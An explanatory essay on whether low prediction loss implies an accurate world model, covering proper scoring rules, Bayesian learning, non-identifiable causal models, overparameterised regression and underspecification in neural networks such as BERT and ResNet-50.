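# Does minimising prediction loss guarantee an accurate model of the world?

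## What prediction loss measures and what accuracy about the world means

Prediction loss measures how badly a model's predictions fit what then happened. Statisticians use it to choose among hypotheses, and engineers use it to train neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to lower the loss. A language model, for instance, learns by predicting the next word or word fragment of a text, and each prediction is checked against the actual text. Prediction loss compares predictions with data rather than comparing the model directly with the world, and there may be few or many steps between the world and the data.

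People usually want more from a model than forecasts. A doctor wants a model of a disease to identify the cause correctly and to predict what happens when someone tries a new drug. Statisticians and philosophers of science have long asked whether a model with low prediction loss will also do these things. The question matters more when a learner has a very large hypothesis space, which is the set of candidate models it can choose from. The space is high-dimensional when it takes many numbers to describe one candidate, and a modern neural network can take billions. A richer space is likely to contain more candidates that make the same predictions on the data but differ in other ways.

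### Log loss and where its minimum lies

Log loss, often called cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, averaged over the data. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. If the model gave an outcome probability 1/2, the loss on that outcome is one bit; at probability 1/8 it is three bits, and at probability zero it is infinite. Training loss is the average over data the learner has already seen, while population loss is the expected loss on fresh data from the same source.

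Suppose the source produces outcome y with probability p(y), and a model forecasts with probabilities q(y). Its expected log loss is −Σ p(y) log q(y), where the sum runs over all outcomes. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits this in two:

expected log loss = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The term H(p) is the entropy of the source. It depends only on the source, and no forecaster's expected log loss can be lower. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with q when the data come from p. It cannot be negative. For every positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1, so the average of ln(q/p) under p, which is the negative of the divergence, is at most Σ q(y) − 1, which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when q(y) = p(y) for every outcome, so expected log loss has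 exactly one minimum, at the source's own distribution.

A bent coin that lands heads 80% of the time has an entropy of 0.722 bits per toss, which is also the average loss of a forecaster who gives heads 80%. A forecaster who gives heads 50% has an average loss of 1 bit, of which 0.278 is KL divergence. One who overestimates the chance of heads at 90% has an average loss of 0.786 bits.

Statisticians call a score with a unique optimum of this kind strictly proper. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out that forecasters care about such scores because they reward honesty. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and they credit the logarithmic case to Good in 1952.

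A loss figure means little on its own, because outside simulations nobody knows the entropy of the source. A loss of 0.79 bits per toss may come from the bent coin and a slightly wrong forecaster, or from a less bent coin and a perfect one. Comparing two models on the same data removes the entropy, which is the same for both, and leaves the difference between their KL divergences. Even then, Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, and one forecaster gives it 100% while another gives it 70%. Brier's score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, favours the forecaster at 100%, whose expected score is 0.01 above the minimum, against 0.04 for the other. Log loss favours the forecaster at 70%, because the other gives zero probability to an outcome that happens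 10% of the time and so has an infinite expected loss.

Most models forecast one thing given another, such as the next word given the words so far. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, such a model minimises expected loss under a strictly proper score if and only if its forecast equals the source's conditional distribution for almost every input. The meaning of "almost every" depends on how often inputs occur in the data, so the guarantee does not cover inputs that never occur. For example, a model of ice-cream sales fitted to days between 0 and 30 degrees can give any forecast for a day of 40 degrees and still minimise expected loss.

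The guarantee covers rare inputs only if the model reaches the exact minimum loss. If a model's loss is 5 bits higher than it could be in a situation that comes up once in a million words, its average loss rises by only 0.000005 bits per word. Real training ends close to the minimum at best, so a trained model may still be badly wrong in such situations.

### The summed loss of a Bayesian learner

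A Bayesian learner begins with prior probabilities for its hypotheses. After each observation it multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, and rescales the weights to sum to one. The result is the posterior. The learner's predictive distribution, its forecast for the next observation, averages the hypotheses' forecasts with the posterior weights. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole data set is a product of one-step forecasts:

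p(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The left-hand side is the marginal likelihood, the probability of all the data under the hypotheses averaged with their prior weights. The negative logarithm of the right-hand side is the learner's log loss summed over the data. The summed log loss therefore equals the negative log marginal likelihood on every sequence, even if none of the hypotheses is true. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, credit Rissanen and Dawid, both writing in 1984, with seeing that the model with the highest marginal likelihood is the one that has forecast the data best as they came in.

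A coin example illustrates the identity. Suppose there are two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 80% of the time and that it lands heads 20% of the time, with equal prior weight, and the tosses are heads, heads, tails. The learner first gives heads a probability of 0.5. Seeing heads moves the weights to 0.8 and 0.2, so it gives the second heads a probability of 0.68. It then gives tails a probability of 0.235. The product of these forecasts is 0.08, which is also the average of 0.128 and 0.032, the probabilities of the whole sequence under the two hypotheses. The total loss is therefore 3.64 bits by either calculation. If the tails had come first, the three forecasts would have been 0.5, 0.32 and 0.5, and the product would still have been 0.08.

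The summed loss is the same for any ordering of the data if each hypothesis gives the data the same probability in any order. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, use this to show that the log marginal likelihood is a sum of cross-validation scores, over every way of holding some of the data out and forecasting it from the rest. In one example, they took 100 noisy points from a straight line and compared a constant, a line and a parabola. With moderate priors on the coefficients, the line correctly scored highest. When they widened the prior variance to 10,000, the constant scored highest, with a log marginal likelihood of −158.8 against −160.8 for the line. The line came out ahead again when they scored only forecasts made after training on at least a tenth of the data. The summed loss includes early forecasts that reflect little except the prior,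 so a learner can have a poor total and still end up with an accurate model.

The KL split also holds for sequences, as *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) states for predictors such as language models. When the data follow a Bayesian reference process, another predictor's expected extra loss is exactly the sum of the KL divergences between the two sets of forecasts at each step. The paper treats separately whether a predictor follows the rules a Bayesian would, such as giving the same forecast when someone shuffles a list whose order carries no information. Breaking that rule adds loss only to the extent that it makes the forecasts worse, so the added loss can be small.

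"Bayesian loss" has several meanings. In decision theory it can mean a loss averaged over the prior, and in learning theory the expected log loss of the predictive distribution on one fresh observation. Some neural-network practitioners use it to mean an ordinary training loss plus a penalty that acts as a prior. Below, it means the summed log loss of the predictive distribution unless stated otherwise.

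### Three meanings of "accurate"

Suppose an office fits regular cycles to decades of gauge readings from one harbour, and the resulting tide table correctly predicts the times of next month's high tides. The table has forecast accuracy, which means making correct forecasts on data like the training data. A model with minimum log loss has this kind of accuracy by definition.

Whether the table's cycles represent anything is a separate question. Tides are caused by the pulls of the moon and the sun on water in a basin of a certain shape. These pulls are latent variables, which means that they affect the gauge's readings but the gauge does not record them. Representational accuracy is agreement between such quantities and what a model represents about them, including how they change over time. People mean this kind of accuracy when they ask whether a learner has a correct world model.

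If the port authority then dredges the channel, the table becomes wrong, while a model with the right depths and physics needs only one new number. Accuracy under change means giving right answers after an intervention, when someone sets a variable, or after a distribution shift, when the situations a model is used in differ from those in its training data. A model with the correct mechanism usually has this accuracy. A model without it can still be accurate by luck, if the change leaves intact the regularities its forecasts depend on.

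### Two causal models with the same loss

Two yes-or-no variables are enough to show the difference between forecast accuracy and the other kinds, even without small samples or rare inputs. Let X be whether someone slept badly and Y whether their mood was low the next day, with 1 meaning yes. In model A, bad sleep causes low mood, with P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2. In model B, low mood causes bad sleep, with P(Y=1) = 0.5, P(X=1 | Y=1) = 0.8 and P(X=1 | Y=0) = 0.2.

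Multiplying out the probabilities in either model gives 0.4 for each pair in which X and Y agree and 0.1 for each pair in which they differ. Both models have a loss of 1.32 bits on an agreeing pair and 3.32 bits on a differing pair, so their losses match on every data set. If one of the models is true, agreeing pairs make up 80% of the data in the long run, and the average loss is 1.72 bits per pair. This equals the entropy of the source, so both models achieve the minimum.

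Keeping someone awake sets X to 1 directly. In model A, mood depends on sleep, so Y=1 has probability 0.8. In model B, sleep has no effect on mood, so the probability stays at 0.5. In a third model, C, a hidden cause such as stress drives both variables. Stress is present half the time, sleep follows it exactly, and mood matches it 80% of the time.

| Model | Loss per pair | P(Y=1) after setting X to 1 | P(X=1) after setting Y to 1 |
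|---|---|---|---|
| A: X causes Y | 1.72 bits | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B: Y causes X | 1.72 bits | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C: a hidden cause drives both | 1.72 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A Bayesian learner does no better on such data. If it starts with equal weight on A and B, every pair multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the posterior is still even after a million pairs. Its forecast for a low mood after enforced wakefulness is the average of the two models' forecasts, 0.65, which is wrong whichever model is true. This failure comes from the data rather than the loss. If A is true and the learner sees trials in which someone has set X to 1, B's loss is 1 bit per trial and A's is 0.722. With that difference of 0.278 bits, about 36 trials would typically move even odds to about a thousand to one in favour of A. The added condition needed here is either data from interventions or prior knowledge that rules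 out one direction of cause.

### Whether truth is anything beyond successful prediction

So far, "accurate about the world" has meant more than forecasting well. *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. It objects to the familiar view that a belief is true when it corresponds to reality, as a good map does to its territory, because that view assumes a territory before anyone has a test for truth. Experience, however, must be assumed, since even doubts about experience arise from it. The essay therefore counts beliefs as "true to the extent they predict what we experience" and rejects the rest on grounds of parsimony. If that is what truth is, a model that predicted all experience perfectly would have nothing left to be wrong about, so there would be no gap between perfect prediction and accuracy.

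A commenter under the essay answered with a toy universe, a large grid of cells that switch on and off by the rules of the Game of Life. A complete list of cell states at every step describes this universe whether or not it contains observers. An inhabitant could never write out the list but could be nearly certain of the rules. The essayist replied that only someone outside the grid can construct the list, and that inhabitants must infer it and may infer wrongly. This seems to concede the point. As the commenter observed, nobody can be literally certain that 7 is prime either, and the possibility that inhabitants are wrong about the list is no reason to doubt that a correct list exists.

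Underdetermination is the problem that evidence may fail to settle which theory is true. Bas van Fraassen gives an example in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He takes Newton's mechanics and adds a claim about the constant velocity at which the solar system's centre of mass moves through absolute space. Each velocity gives a different theory. All of these theories predict the same observations in every possible experiment, but at most one is true. Van Fraassen is not a scientific realist. He holds that science aims at theories that are right about what people can observe, and that accepting a theory only commits someone to believing it is right about that. But he agrees with realists that theories with identical observable consequences can differ in truth. He and the realists disagree about whether anyone has grounds to believe one of them.

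The two sides of this dispute disagree about a model's accuracy only in cases like absolute velocity, which loss cannot settle on any data. Someone who equates truth with predicted experience should still distinguish model A from model B, because the models predict different aftermaths for a night of enforced wakefulness, which is a possible experience. On that view, a model that correctly predicted *all* possible experience would be true. But a training set is a small and lopsided sample of possible experience, and most of the failures that worry practitioners occur when a model does well on the sample and badly on the rest.

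### When the objective departs from the aim of inquiry

In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge distinguishes what scientists may value for its own sake (truth, knowledge and understanding) from what they value as a means, which includes predictive competence. The research context determines whether truth, knowledge or understanding comes first. A machine-learning objective that rewards a means such as predictive competence can therefore diverge from the scientific goal it is supposed to serve, whether or not the researchers know it.

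Boge uses AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino-acid sequence, as an example of a system knowingly trained to predict an outcome rather than to model the mechanism behind it. Biologists have three questions about folding: which forces determine the shape, how the chain reaches it so fast, and how to work out the shape from the sequence. AlphaFold2 addresses only the third. Its main loss term measures distances between atoms in the predicted and the true structure, and no term rewards getting the forces or the pathway right. Boge does not find this alarming, partly because the network may have learned some of the mechanism anyway. In a 2022 study that Boge cites, Roney and Ovchinnikov gave the system single sequences with decoy structures, which prevented it from using evolutionary comparisons. Its confidence still tracked how close each decoy was to the real shape,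 and they concluded that it had learned something like an energy function. Even if they are right, an energy function falls short of a folding mechanism, and Boge adds that extracting it from the network may be very hard.

Boge is alarmed, however, by a case from particle physics. Physicists trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on simulated images of ordinary particle jets. They treated a jet that the network rebuilt badly as a possible sign of new physics. Early results looked promising, but when Finke and colleagues (2021) swapped the roles of the ordinary and anomalous jets, the detector stopped working. The original anomalies had been more complex images than the ordinary jets, and a network trained on complex images could rebuild the simple ones too. Finke and colleagues traced the problem to the squared-error loss, which falls fastest when the network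 concentrates on bright pixels. The loss measured how well the network rebuilt an image, which was not a reliable guide to whether the jet was anomalous.

Neither system used log loss as its main objective, so the KL argument does not apply to them directly. Switching to log loss would give them a cleaner target, the distribution of ordinary jets, but knowing that distribution perfectly would not be enough to determine which unusual jets come from new physics.

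### Where a gap can open

Too little data is the most familiar cause of a gap between training loss and population loss. After three heads in three tosses, the hypothesis with the lowest training loss is a coin that always lands heads. Its training loss is zero, but its population loss is infinite if the real coin can land tails. Linear regression with more unknowns than observations has the same problem, because its parameters can change in some directions without changing the training loss. More data of the same kind normally fixes both problems. Until then, a sensible prior helps. *The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025) proves that when the truth is in the hypothesis space, the prior weight near it limits a Bayesian learner's excess loss.

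Statisticians call a hypothesis space misspecified when none of its hypotheses matches the source. Suppose a device strictly alternates heads and tails, and a learner's hypotheses all describe independent tosses. With enough data the learner settles on a fair coin, and its loss stays at 1 bit per toss, although the source has no entropy after the first toss. Fong and Holmes say that in such cases Bayesian updating targets the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the source. Here that is the fair coin, which is the best forecaster available but a false description of the device. The loss curve flattens just as it would if the learner had found the truth. A wider hypothesis space fixes this if it contains hypotheses in which each toss depends on the previous one.

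Even with unlimited data and the true hypothesis among those considered, a learner can minimise prediction loss and still end up with an inaccurate model, because different hypotheses can make the same predictions. The models of sleep and mood are one example. Another is a linear regression of crop yield on two fertilisers that the farmer always applies in the same proportion. The data determine the fertilisers' joint effect but not how much each one contributes. Statisticians say that such models lack identifiability, the property that two hypotheses with the same predictions must be the same, up to some harmless relabelling. Restoring identifiability requires a different kind of data or a restriction on the hypotheses. Without either, the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit equally well, determines which one it learns.

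The data may also record something other than the facts of interest. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, a model can learn to predict its readings perfectly, and the lower the loss, the more faithfully the model reproduces the error. Boge mentions a case with higher stakes, the recidivism software COMPAS, which picked up racial biases from the past court decisions it was trained on. Court decisions are an imperfect record of what defendants did, and the loss cannot reflect the difference unless the data include other evidence about the defendants.

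## Linear regression with more unknowns than observations

Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. With 1,000 features and 100 observations, it is about the simplest learner with a high-dimensional hypothesis space, and we can work out how much of the true weight vector it learns using basic geometry.

Suppose each input xᵢ is a list of 1,000 numbers, all independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Such inputs are isotropic, which means that they favour no direction in the 1,000-dimensional space. The outcome is yᵢ = t · xᵢ, where t is the list of true weights and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. There is no noise. The learner chooses weights w to minimise the squared error:

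L(w) = ½ Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

If a model forecasts a bell curve of fixed width centred on w · x, its log loss is a constant plus a multiple of the squared error.

### Why part of the error is orthogonal to training

Gradient descent starts here with all weights at zero and repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient is

∇L(w) = Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

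Each term is an observed input multiplied by the model's current error on it. Every step is therefore a weighted sum of the 100 inputs, so w stays in their span, the set of all such sums, which has 100 dimensions out of 1,000. *Fit without fear* (2021) uses this to show where gradient descent ends up, and *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) notes that the steps stay in the span for a broad range of losses, not just squared error.

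We can write the true weights as t = a + b, where a lies in the span and b is perpendicular to every observed input. Since b · xᵢ = 0 for each observation, yᵢ = a · xᵢ, so b has no effect on the training data and a fits it perfectly. No other weights in the span do, because the difference between two perfect fits is perpendicular to every input, and the only vector in the span with that property is zero. With small enough steps, gradient descent therefore converges to a and reaches zero training loss. The learned weights still differ from the true weights by b, which is perpendicular to every gradient descent step, so minimising the loss does nothing to reduce this error.

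The size of b follows from symmetry. We can choose 1,000 perpendicular axes so that the first 100 lie in the span. Because the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, each axis accounts for an average of a thousandth of the squared length of t, so a has on average 10% of it and b has 90%. a's share has a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percentage points between data sets. The cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights is the length of a divided by the length of t, or about √0.1 ≈ 0.32, so the angle is about 72 degrees. A random guess at the direction of t would typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so the learned weights do contain information about t, but they miss most of it.

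The starting point matters because training never changes the perpendicular part of the weights. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) describes training as converging to the perfect fit closest to the start. If the learner starts from random weights of the same length as t, its final squared error is on average twice that of a learner starting from zero. A penalty on the squared length of the weights removes the dependence on the starting point. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small penalty brings gradient descent close to a, wherever it starts.

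Starting at zero is an inductive bias towards short weight vectors. Any other perfect fit is the sum of a and a vector perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras it is longer. This bias is unhelpful if the truth has a structure that short vectors lack. Suppose at most five of the 1,000 true weights are non-zero. Any two candidates with at most five non-zero weights differ in at most ten weights, and 100 random equations rule out any non-zero difference in ten unknowns. A learner that considered only such candidates would recover t exactly from the same 100 observations, while gradient descent from zero would recover only about a tenth of t's squared length.

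### Errors that more data corrects and errors it does not

The missing 90% would show up as error on new data from the same source. For isotropic inputs, the expected squared error on a new observation equals the squared distance between the learned and true weights, so training has reduced the population loss by only 10%, even though the training loss is zero. The span grows with more observations, and with 1,000 it fills the whole space.

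| Observations | Average share of squared length recovered | Approximate cosine with the true weights | Error on fresh data, relative to always predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.32 | 90% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 900 | 90% | 0.95 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1 | 0% |

More data would not help the farmer who always applies two fertilisers together. Suppose he always uses equal amounts, and the first fertiliser adds one unit of yield per unit applied while the second does nothing, so the true weights are (1, 0). The two features are equal on every field, so every gradient changes both weights by the same amount, and training from zero ends at (0.5, 0.5). These weights predict every harvest perfectly, so the population loss is zero, as it is for any two weights that sum to one.

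The error appears only when the farmer stops using the two fertilisers together. If he drops the first, the model predicts half a unit of yield from each unit of the second, but he gets none. The model forecasts yields perfectly while the farm is run as it is now, but it is wrong about what each fertiliser does and about what happens when the farmer changes how he uses them. Data from a single field treated with only one of the fertilisers would correct it.

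Features in real data are more often nearly equal than exactly equal. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.999. The weights (0.5, 0.5) then have a population loss of only 0.05% of the outcome's variance. Gradient descent also corrects these weights slowly, because its speed along a direction is proportional to the variance of the inputs in that direction. The difference between the weights takes about 2,000 times as many steps to learn as their sum. A learner that stops once its loss is low will therefore have learned only the sum, even though the data in principle determine both weights.

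### A Bayesian learner's beliefs about the unseen direction

A Bayesian learner might start with a standard normal prior, which gives every weight an independent bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Its beliefs are then independent along any set of perpendicular directions. The observations carry information only about the part of the weights in their span, so the learner's beliefs along directions perpendicular to that span don't change. After 100 observations, the posterior is a single point in 100 dimensions and is the same as the prior in the other 900. Its mean is a, which is also the answer that gradient descent from zero gives.

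The Bayesian learner's advantage is that its forecasts include its uncertainty. On the farm, the posterior mean is (0.5, 0.5), but the difference between the weights is as uncertain as it was before the first harvest. For a field with one unit of each fertiliser, the learner forecasts a yield of 1 with no uncertainty. For a field with one unit of the first alone, its forecast has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The true yield is 1, which is less than one standard deviation from the mean.

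This width comes entirely from the prior. Someone who began with a variance of 100 instead of 1 would be ten times as unsure about the single-fertiliser field, and no harvest from the farm would reduce that difference. A belief along an unseen direction will still change if the prior links that direction to something the data reveal. For example, a learner who is certain that exactly one fertiliser works, and thinks each equally likely, will conclude from the harvests that the weights are either (1, 0) or (0, 1), but will stay at even odds between them, as with the two models of sleep and mood.

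### Few bad minima, but many good ones

Researchers once feared that gradient descent on neural networks would get stuck in bad local minima, where every direction leads uphill but the loss is still far above its lowest value. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued that such traps are rare when there are many parameters. Most points where the gradient is zero are saddle points, from which some directions lead up and others down. As a rough picture, if each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, about one such point in a thousand would be a minimum with ten directions, and practically none would be with 1,000.

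The theory behind this, which comes from the statistical physics of random functions, implies that points with a high loss are almost always saddles, while the minima lie close to the lowest possible loss. Dauphin and colleagues tested it on small networks trained on shrunken images. As the theory predicts, points with higher error had a larger share of directions in which the loss falls. Their practical concern was speed, because saddles are often surrounded by plateaus where training is very slow.

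The optimistic argument extends this to learning in general. If there is nearly always a way to reduce error further, a learner that keeps doing so will seldom get stuck with a false view of the world. People also act, suffer from their mistakes and revise their beliefs, so perhaps they too move towards beliefs more stable and closer to the truth over time.

Even if the premise about loss surfaces is true, the regression with 1,000 weights shows that the conclusion does not follow. This regression has no bad minima. Wherever its gradient is zero, the sum of the inputs, each weighted by the model's error on it, is zero. Because 100 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent, that sum can be zero only if every error is zero. Gradient descent can therefore stop only at a perfect fit, and *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* shows that the errors shrink at a geometric rate.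 But the learned weights still miss 90% of the squared length of the true weight vector.

The saddle-point argument is about how low the loss gets, but whether the learner finds the true weights depends on which of the equally low points it reaches. In the regression, the loss curves upwards in 100 directions and is flat in 900. Adding weights without adding observations adds flat directions. Dauphin and colleagues found many nearly flat directions in their networks too, although flatness alone does not prove that a network is missing anything, because some changes to its parameters, such as swapping two identical units, leave its predictions unchanged for every input.

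The argument fails in the same way for people who never have the relevant experience. The farmer can believe all his life that both fertilisers work without seeing a harvest worse than he expected. The optimism is more justified for learners that choose what to observe, since they can look for a case in which the remaining candidates predict different results, such as a field with only one fertiliser.

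### Training runs that score alike and generalise differently

Neural networks have the same problem, which is easiest to see when researchers train one network several times and change only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good scores on held-out data. They distinguish this from cases in which a model learns the wrong feature because that feature predicts well in the training data. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every well-trained copy of such a network should have the same flaw. An underspecified procedure can return a good model, but the held-out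 score cannot distinguish it from the others.

D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from early data. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give growth of 0.2 a day, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and less than 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data by gradient descent, the starting value of D determined which forecast they got. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

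Like the nearly equal features, many genetic variants are so closely correlated that geneticists pick one from each cluster to represent the rest. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different set of representatives, and trained them on mostly British participants in a large health database, the UK Biobank. All of them did about equally well on held-out British data, but their scores varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so choosing the predictor that did best on British data was little help in finding one that did well on the other participants.

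The same study trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times. Its accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between runs. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The size of the increase depends on the type of image, and on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings the standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

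In the best-known case, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took BERT, an early language model from Google, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) in 100 separate runs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs began with the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples. They then tested the fine-tuned models on sentence pairs that share their words but not their meaning. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On such swaps of subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

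No run scored above 4% on similar pairs with a passive sentence, such as judging whether "The student was stopped by the doctor" implies "The student stopped the doctor". All of the runs had learned to trust shared words to some extent, and the seed affected how much. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many minima that the network is equally likely to reach. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the runs that generalised and the runs that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss surface. The regression has a single flat minimum, whereas this loss surface seems to have at least two basins of about the same depth.

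These results are old, and BERT and ResNet-50 are small by current standards. The results also compare accuracy, which is a cruder measure than loss. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) uses the loss itself. Yang and Park trained 278 small language models that differed only in their seed. The training text contained geometric facts about 5,175 real cities, such as the distance between two of them, and identified each city only by a code. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. In each fine-tuning example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test mixed the two groups.

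The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Lower loss was only weakly associated with better generalisation (correlation −0.41). The 27 models with the lowest loss included two of the 15 best generalisers, about as many as 27 models chosen at random would include. A 5% band is not especially narrow, because the models' KL divergences may differ proportionally more than their losses. But Yang and Park report that the variation persisted when they matched the losses as closely as they could. They attribute the variation to differences in how the models represent the cities.

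It is less clear how much this matters for large language models. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found language modelling largely stable. Yang and Park fine-tuned public models of this kind, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, on facts about invented people and places. On questions that required combining two facts seen only separately in training, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds for the smaller model and from 30% to 54% for the larger. Both findings can be right, since models may agree on most ordinary measures and still differ on a test of something new. Nobody has trained a frontier model with hundreds of seeds, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will. In medical imaging, where retraining is cheaper, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation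 between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

An experiment on grammar closely resembles the case of two features that are always equal. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small networks to turn statements into questions, using only examples on which two rules agree. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different answers for a sentence like "The dog that can bark will sleep", where the correct question begins with "will" but the first-auxiliary rule puts "can" first. All 50 runs, each with a different random seed, scored 100% on held-out examples of the ambiguous kind. On sentences that separate the rules, results depended on the seed when the rest of the training data was mixed. The runs that stabilised scored either about 100% or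 about 0%, so each had adopted a single rule. Linear regression instead splits the weight evenly between two equal features.

The rest of the training data consisted of statements that the networks had to copy. When all of these statements had a clause in the middle, like the one about the dog, most seeds learned the correct rule. When none did, none of the 50 seeds learned it. The copied sentences never showed how to form a question, so they did not directly rule out the wrong rule. Qin and colleagues' explanation is that predicting sentences with a clause in the middle requires a network to track which verb belongs to which subject. A network that already does this for copying has the structure it needs for the correct rule.

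## Bayesian learning when the truth is among the hypotheses

Each network that learned to form questions settled on a single rule, which depended partly on the random seed. A Bayesian learner instead keeps all its hypotheses and predicts with a weighted average of their forecasts. If one of the hypotheses is true and has a positive prior probability, the learner's total log loss can exceed that hypothesis's by at most a fixed amount, however many predictions it makes.

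### A limit on the total excess loss

Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The probability that the learner gives to a whole data sequence, m, is the weighted average of the probabilities that its hypotheses give. No term in this average is negative, so m is at least as large as the true hypothesis's own term:

m(y₁, …, yₙ) ≥ w × p(y₁, …, yₙ)

Here p is the probability under the true hypothesis. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

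−log₂ m ≤ −log₂ p + log₂(1/w)

The left-hand side is the learner's summed log loss, and −log₂ p is the summed loss of a forecaster who knew the truth from the start. The learner's loss exceeds the forecaster's by at most log₂(1/w). If the truth has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the excess is at most 20 bits, however many observations and rival hypotheses there are. The observations need not be independent. Ryabko (2019) uses the same step in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* to combine infinitely many forecasters into one.

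The expected excess loss is the sum of the expected KL divergences at each step, so a limit of 20 bits means the expected divergence can be 0.1 bits or more on at most 200 steps.

The bound does not determine when those steps come. Suppose a learner gives almost all its weight to the hypothesis that a device always produces heads, and 2⁻²⁰ to the hypothesis that it produces a million heads and then only tails. If the second hypothesis is true, the learner has no loss for a million tosses, then loses exactly 20 bits on the first tail and nothing afterwards.

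Ray Solomonoff applied this idea to all the computer programs that generate forecasts. In his method, called Solomonoff induction, each program is a hypothesis, and a program of k bits has a prior weight of about 2⁻ᵏ. If a program of 1,000 bits computes the true probabilities, the total excess loss is at most about 1,000 bits. Changing the programming language changes this figure by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two languages. No computer can carry out the procedure exactly, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever finish.

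*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) describes a related theorem about forecasts of the whole future rather than the next observation. Blackwell and Dubins proved it in 1962. If two Bayesians agree about which events are possible, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event almost surely goes to zero as they see more of the same data. It is enough for one of them to allow for everything the other thinks possible. A learner that gives the truth a positive weight w meets this condition, because it gives every event at least w times its true probability. Its forecasts therefore merge with the true ones, although, as the device shows, this may take a long time.

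The standard guarantee that Bayesian learning will merge with the truth requires the truth to be in the hypothesis space from the start. Wenmackers and Romeijn proposed a form of Bayesian learning in which scientists can add hypotheses as they think of them. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that their proposal loses this guarantee, and offers a version that keeps a form of it.

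### Rivals that predict alike

Hypotheses that agree on the probability of every possible data set, as the two models of sleep and mood do, keep their prior odds however much data arrives.

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) describes someone who hears the results of a series of coin tosses and has to work out whether the coin is biased two-thirds towards heads or two-thirds towards tails, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Suppose the six combinations are equally likely at first, and the coin is really a dime biased towards heads. The tosses will move almost all the probability to the three hypotheses with a heads bias, but it will remain equally divided among them.

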